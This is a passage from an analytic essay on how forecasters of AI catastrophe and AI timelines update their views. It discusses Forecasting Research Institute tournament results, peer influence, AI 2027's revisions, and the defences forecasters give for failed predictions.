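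The two sides disagreed much more about explosive growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The highest forecast from a sceptic, 11.2%, was below the lowest from a concerned participant, 15%. But ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. This is good evidence that the two disputes are separate, since someone who changed their mind about growth could become either more or less worried about catastrophe.

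Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement. Their conclusion covers only the events they asked about, each considered separately, and people may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. For instance, participants forecast the chance of catastrophe twice for a case in which AI kills a growing number of people in two separate incidents. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any such incidents.

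### Similar fears, different dates

The groups agreed more about the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

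| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics gave a 30% chance of disaster within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They mainly disagreed about when it would come. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful AI or find it too expensive. Economists give similar reasons for doubting explosive growth.

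A sceptic who found the idea of dangerous AI ridiculous, or feared looking foolish for taking it seriously, would be unlikely to have given it a 30% chance. But forecasters risk less embarrassment by conceding something about the year 2700 than about the next few decades, when colleagues will still be around to remember it. The pattern fits the stated arguments about slow technological change, but also a reluctance to make alarming predictions that might soon look wrong.

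### What counts as evidence

Some of the disagreement seems to go beyond AI, although Rosenberg and colleagues offer only a few observations about this. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted predictions that relied on many steps of theory, and wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theory and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

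Each camp also thought that the other's future required an unlikely chain of events. One concerned participant said that sceptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for it to survive. If extinction needs four independent failures, each with a 30% chance, the risk of extinction is under 1%. If survival needs four independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 34%. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the forecaster largely determines the answer by choosing which outcome to treat as requiring a chain of events.

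It's unclear why some people start from theory and others from historical averages. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may play a role, but they didn't measure how much any of these mattered.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project includes some hints about personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered emails more readily, which suggests they may have been more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. But nobody gave the participants a personality test. Most of the sceptics were also experienced in forecasting tournaments, where people get used to completing long lists of questions on time, and many of the concerned participants were researchers with other work to do. The same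 people might have behaved differently if the project had been about their own research.

### Whose change of mind would matter?

Among all the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030, up from about 0.4% in 2022. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say their estimate of the chance of catastrophe had halved. In both cases, the group's peers would have moved towards the opposing camp. The table gives each group's median answers. Each median was calculated separately, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

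| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance that it happens | Catastrophe if it does | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Value compared with a crystal ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters become more worried | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
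| Alignment researchers become less worried | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |

If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts. One explained that those researchers seemed to think very differently, so someone who found them unconvincing now had no obvious reason to follow them later. Most participants expected the researchers not to change their minds. In that case, the concerned group would become more worried and the sceptics would stay where they were, so the camps would probably move further apart.

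Peers also mattered because much of the evidence that each side was waiting for would depend on the judgement of people it already trusted. The sceptics' second most informative question was whether a panel of top superforecasters would be over 90% confident that a technology capable of killing everyone would exist by 2100. One of the concerned group's best questions was whether experts of its own choosing would judge that a theoretical solution to the alignment problem had appeared. If these experts approved a solution, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

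The values in the last column are small because any single event before 2030 provides little evidence about 2100. Finding out whether explosive growth occurs by 2070 would be worth almost four times as much to the concerned group as learning the alignment researchers' opinions. But the peer questions scored higher than every other question about the near future, including whether AI could perform particular tasks and whether governments would regulate it.

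### Peers as evidence, or as company

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants may have deferred to their social or intellectual peers, which is normative influence. The researchers think informational influence is more likely, because people whom participants trust would probably change their minds only after learning something important.

Their main reason is that participants who were asked to forecast catastrophe "if superforecasters become more worried" seem to have imagined what the world would be like in 2030 if that had happened. For the median superforecaster to go from 0.4% to 5%, AI would probably have done something frightening. A sceptic can expect to be more worried in that world without caring what other superforecasters think of them.

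The size of the sceptics' response is at least consistent with this. If they wanted above all to agree with their peers, they should have moved to 5% or more along with the median superforecaster, since extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, but the median sceptic would go only to 1%. However, someone could give that figure either because they shade their private forecast part of the way towards the group's or because they sincerely treat the group's opinion as fairly weak evidence.

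People would also find it hard to report normative influence in a questionnaire. Few forecasters would predict that they will change their minds to avoid standing out, and those who do may believe they are following the evidence. Participants' predictions about themselves weren't very reliable either. The concerned group often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them became less worried during the project because policymakers were paying more attention. One lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement on AI risk by most of the field's leading figures. That person was reacting to other people's opinions, but apparently took them as evidence that society might coordinate to slow AI down.

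Even if Rosenberg and colleagues are right, social identity could still affect the forecasts by determining whose opinions count as evidence. A sceptic may trust superforecasters because they have been accurate, and a concerned participant may trust alignment researchers because they know the technology. Both are sensible reasons. But people also tend to think well of the judgement of people who agree with them, and someone who spends years among superforecasters or alignment researchers will hear many more good arguments from that side. Members of each group would then influence one another by sharing information, but social identity would determine whose information they trusted, so neither of the two explanations covers this case by itself.

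When forecasters trust only their own camp, evidence can also stay hidden, as it does with herding. If 11 sceptics each saw something worrying in 2028 but waited for other superforecasters to react, each might conclude that the others had seen nothing.

Experiments could separate the two kinds of influence. If peers matter because of what they know, their opinion should lose most of its influence once a forecaster has seen the same evidence and heard their reasons. If forecasters want to fit in, they should still move towards their peers' view after seeing and hearing all of this, and move further when their peers will see their answers. Researchers could show everyone the same file, tell a random half what their peers concluded from it, and make some answers public and others anonymous.

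It would also help to compare people with the same credentials in different camps. Several of the concerned participants had strong public records of accurate short-term forecasts, which superforecasters usually respect. If sceptics trust people for their accuracy, they should have given these participants more weight than other members of the concerned group, and nearly as much as a fellow superforecaster with a similar record. If they gave them much less weight than that superforecaster, it would suggest that group membership itself mattered, although a sceptic could reply that a good record on elections doesn't qualify anyone to forecast extinction.

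The institute's question will provide another opportunity in 2030, when somebody will have to ask the tournament's superforecasters for a new forecast. Before publishing the new median, researchers could show it to a random half of the 11 original sceptics and ask all 11 for a fresh forecast in private. Such a small group would reveal only a large effect, so it would be better to include the tournament's other superforecasters too. If those who saw the median moved towards it in private, they would probably be treating it as evidence, whereas if they moved only when they had to sign their names, they would be going along with their colleagues.

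## Did forecasters change their minds as evidence arrived?

Another way to look for motivated reasoning is to check whether forecasters respond less to unwelcome results than to equally strong welcome ones. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth a 20% chance and would rather it didn't happen. One result is three times as likely if such growth is coming, and the next is three times as likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the forecast should rise to 43% and then return to 20%. If the forecaster gives the unwelcome result only half its proper weight in log-odds and the welcome one its full weight, the forecast will rise to 30% and then fall to 13%, so balanced evidence will have made the forecaster more sceptical.

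Slow updating doesn't by itself show motivated reasoning, because a strong prior has the same effect. A forecaster who starts at 1% should reach only about 3% after a result that triples the odds. Someone who gives all evidence half its proper weight, welcome or not, will still finish where they started if the evidence for and against is equally strong. Even if forecasters respond more to welcome evidence than to unwelcome evidence, the difference is hard to measure when nobody knows how strong each piece of evidence was.

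It can also be unclear which results a forecaster would welcome. A researcher who warns that AI may kill everyone presumably hopes to be wrong, but would lose standing if the warning later looked silly.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to four results that AI later achieved. Three are scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and the understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is a gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

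| What AI achieved | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so by less. They gave the four results probabilities two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. All four results came from general improvement in the same kind of AI system, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. One surprise of this size favours the experts' view by only about 3 to 1, while four independent ones would favour it by about 65 to 1.

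Across all 38 questions, neither the experts nor the superforecasters were more accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts had done worse than the superforecasters on some other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

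Experts therefore expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth in only one. Specialists may overrate whatever they work on, which would be a kind of motivated reasoning. Or they may just know more about what their field could achieve than about what holds it back. The scores fit either explanation.

The typical participant was also less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that existing trends would continue. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Superforecasters who argue from slow historical change and AI insiders who argue from steep curves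 can each find some support in these results.

Participants' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. If either the worried or the unworried were generally bad at handling evidence, they should have scored worse. But a bias confined to AI could easily go undetected in scores that also covered questions about nuclear weapons and carbon capture. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters thought this 1% likely, and domain experts 9%.

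### The same people, nine months later

A group's median forecast may move because its membership has changed. This is a particular problem for public sites such as Metaculus, where anyone can join or leave. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) follows named individuals to avoid the problem.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the problem because it can put the same question to the same people twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered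 both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved over nine months, whereas four months of argument in 2022 had barely changed either group's forecasts. Events therefore seem to have had more effect than debate, which fits Clancy's view that the arguments were weak. The superforecasters started with lower forecasts than the experts and changed them more. We would expect the opposite if they were protecting a sceptical position.

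There are two reasons for caution. The Institute publishes the panel's forecasts, so some superforecasters may have been following the experts as well as the evidence. The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed about which way to move: 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

By spring 2026, the two groups were giving similar dates for artificial general intelligence, which the Institute defined as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The forecasts assumed that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

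Even after these revisions, the panel may have been updating too slowly. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

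Forecasters in the spring 2026 survey predicted METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The best model at the time had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

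If forecasters update correctly, their forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. Three underestimates in a row, in 2022, 2025 and 2026, suggest that experts and superforecasters both gave too little weight to fast progress, but the pattern doesn't show why. Forecasters may dislike making predictions that sound extravagant, but people also tend to underestimate exponential growth in subjects they have no feelings about.

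Enthusiasts made different errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of these people were recruited through an AI newsletter and its author's social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
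| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were too low for hacking and much too low for revenue. If excitement had inflated them, most of the errors should have been on the high side. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI estimates that with the correct one they would still have forecast only about $19 billion. They did overestimate how much the public would worry about AI, which could happen if they spend their days with people who worry about it.

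Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect transformative AI to take decades, which is roughly Erdil's view. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores therefore don't show which side is right about the economy.

### AI 2027: later, then sooner

The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. He had already made a reputation with a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post read four years later like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, so a bold forecast can bring professional rewards as well as ridicule.

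In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Early the next year, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. The clearest shortfall was in programming, where the scenario had the best AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 and the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

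The group could have reported a more flattering number, since a simple average of the individual predictions gave 75% and their median was 84%. The graders preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less important than what AI could do. That choice is some evidence against wishful grading, although people who hope for more time may have welcomed the lower figure.

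Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră…* (2026), which relays a Guardian report on the shift, quotes Malcolm Murray, a risk expert who thought people were starting to appreciate the enormous inertia that slows change in the real world.

A few months later, both men reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. Their main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a slightly stronger milestone had been 2030. After a year of slow AI progress and a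 few months of fast progress, he was roughly back where he had started, which is what we would expect if he gave both equal weight.

Part of the April revision followed from data. METR had published a new version of its time horizons, and recent models showed them doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Another part was a judgement that nobody else can check. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Lowering the requirement is reasonable if the model's performance gave him evidence about what an automated coder needs, but a person who wanted an earlier date could do the same.

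By August the group had added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project forecast assumes that the speed AI adds, which is uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The added speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

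The estimate depends on which source one trusts for the current uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026. METR's independent measurements put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures too low because programmers who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of Kokotajlo's own estimate of 2, the same calculation takes about 44 months, which delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by almost two years.

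Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but he argues that a constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the growth rate. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If the exaggeration tripled during that time, the true growth was only fourfold, and the doubling time was 3.5 months instead of 2. The earlier of the two surveys also covered only heavy users of Anthropic's programming tool, which could affect the comparison.

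All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They admit they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", and say they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, though Lifland did see those of a simplified version. Kokotajlo also settled on a doubling time of five months partly because two researchers he respects, one of them Lifland, thought the one he had calculated was too fast. This is openly recorded informational influence, and it means their forecasts aren't fully independent.

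Another round of revisions came in November 2026, after METR reported from inside Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano now predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi agreed with the direction of the changes but thought many people should have made them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the same pace. He questioned whether they had needed "three people from METR" to believe it.

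Forecasters had good reason to wait for an outside evaluator's report, which is stronger evidence than the claims of a company that benefits from excitement. Some may instead have waited until people they respected had revised their forecasts. Either reason for waiting would produce many revisions in the same week.

### Explaining a failed forecast

Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, spent two decades collecting political forecasts from experts and asking them to explain the ones that failed. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) lists the defences they used. Some said the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had intervened. Others said the event had almost happened, or would still happen later. Experts who had been wrong used these defences much more readily than experts who had been right, and they changed their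 minds less than their own earlier statements required.

Any of these defences can be true. If someone forecasts a boom after a tax cut and parliament rejects the tax cut, the forecast hasn't failed. An explanation is more credible if the forecaster gave it before the outcome was known, and more useful if it leads to a new prediction that could also fail.

Sceptics have to account for the tests that AI has passed far earlier than forecast. The most dramatic example comes from thezvi's *AI #196*, which reported in late November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A single blogger's account is not confirmation, but if it is right, the proof is a far greater surprise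 than the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

Sceptical economists can reply that they never expected such achievements to change growth much, and they said so before most of the results of 2026. For example, the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed up to February thought substantial AI progress was likely but still forecast ordinary growth. Moll and Imas hold a similar position. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to output in the year it appears, so it doesn't contradict their view.

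Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament can't use this reply to defend their forecasts of the tests themselves, which were too low. They can still use it to defend their views about the economy and catastrophe, if those views never depended on slow progress in mathematics. The follow-up project gives some support for this, since its sceptics expected AI to surpass people in nearly every field by 2100 and based their doubts on how long the rest would take.

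Other replies came only after the result. When GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 hard programming problems (33%), a reader commented under the Institute's post that the forecast had missed by less than it seemed. Earlier models had solved one problem each, but not all the same one, so together they had already solved three. The point is fair, but the panel had forecast the score of the best single model, and nobody had proposed combining the models' results beforehand.

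People who expect explosive growth have to explain why the US economy still looks ordinary. The latest figures in the surveys are 2.4% for growth and 4.2% for unemployment. AI's usefulness has also lagged behind its test scores. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. By contrast, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts predicted. But at $30 billion, it is only about 0.1% of US output, so it can double several times before the effect is visible in national statistics.

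The fast forecasts had partly predicted that AI's early effects would be small. *AI 2027* predicted that AI personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use in 2025, and they did. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios barely differ before 2027, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't count against the extreme one. They published their scenarios in 2026, after seeing that effects had been small but before the years that will test the scenarios.

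The table sets out the main explanations and when people gave them.

| Awkward result | Explanation | When people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes tests early | Capable AI will raise growth only a little | Before most of the 2026 results |
| GPT-5.2 reaches 33% on hard programming problems | Earlier models had together solved 20% | Afterwards |
| *AI 2027* runs behind schedule | 2027 was the most likely year, not the median | Beforehand, but not prominently |
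| *AI 2027* runs behind schedule | Events are following the story at a lower speed | Afterwards, with new dates |
| The public worries little about AI | The survey question may be a poor measure | Afterwards |
| Growth is still ordinary | The scenarios diverge only after 2027 | Before the years that will test it |

The difference between the most likely year and the median caused much of the confusion over *AI 2027*. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10% has 2027 as the most likely year but 2030 as the median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for exaggerating the change by comparing the *AI 2027* group's old most likely year with its new medians. The group concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. A title with a single year attracts more attention than a wide range of dates,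 and the group benefited from that attention before it had to correct the impression.

Saying that events are running at 65% speed closely resembles the defence, described by Tetlock, that only the timing was wrong. A forecaster could keep defending any prediction by lowering the speed each year. The AI Futures Project made its version easier to disprove by calculating that, if progress continued at that speed, the change from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It also named in advance the numbers to watch in 2026. In *AI 2027*, by the end of that year, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion, and AI speeds up AI software research by a factor of 1.9.

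The August update is harder to defend as a measurement. It raised the estimated speed to 70–90%, but the group had dropped its older predictions from the calculation, including one of its worst misses, the mid-2025 programming score. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change of method. The group also called its prediction about public concern its largest error and wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. It might not have questioned the measure if the survey had matched its prediction.

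In the same update, the group announced that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, although some of the authors hadn't been allowing for them. The new condition is sensible, because a delay imposed by a government wouldn't show how hard AI is to build. But it also lets the group defend a missed forecast by saying the condition wasn't met. If companies slow down for a few months and the automated coder arrives two years late, people will disagree about how much of the delay the slowdown explains.

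Forecasts without a stated probability are even easier to defend after they fail. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that some of Anthropic's statements sound as if it thinks the prediction is more than 50% likely, while others are weaker. If the prediction fails, Anthropic could therefore describe the failure as a surprise or as something it had always allowed for. Redwood's writer expected events to clearly disprove the prediction by mid-2027 and described what would happen instead, including AI that roughly doubles the speed of research engineering.

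*Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* applies a stricter standard to Aschenbrenner's forecasts from 2024. He expected secret methods to give US companies a durable lead, which the scorecard marks as wrong because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It leaves his forecast of artificial general intelligence by 2027 open, with 18 months to go. It doesn't count fast-growing revenue as a success because revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year that he had sketched.

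Sceptics have published fewer dated predictions of this kind, so their failures are harder to find. An economist who says that test scores don't matter could name a growth rate that would change their mind. Moll came close by betting that US output per person won't grow by 15% in any year up to 2033. But he would still win if growth reached 11% in 2032, even though that is closer to 15% than to the 4–5% that he and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.
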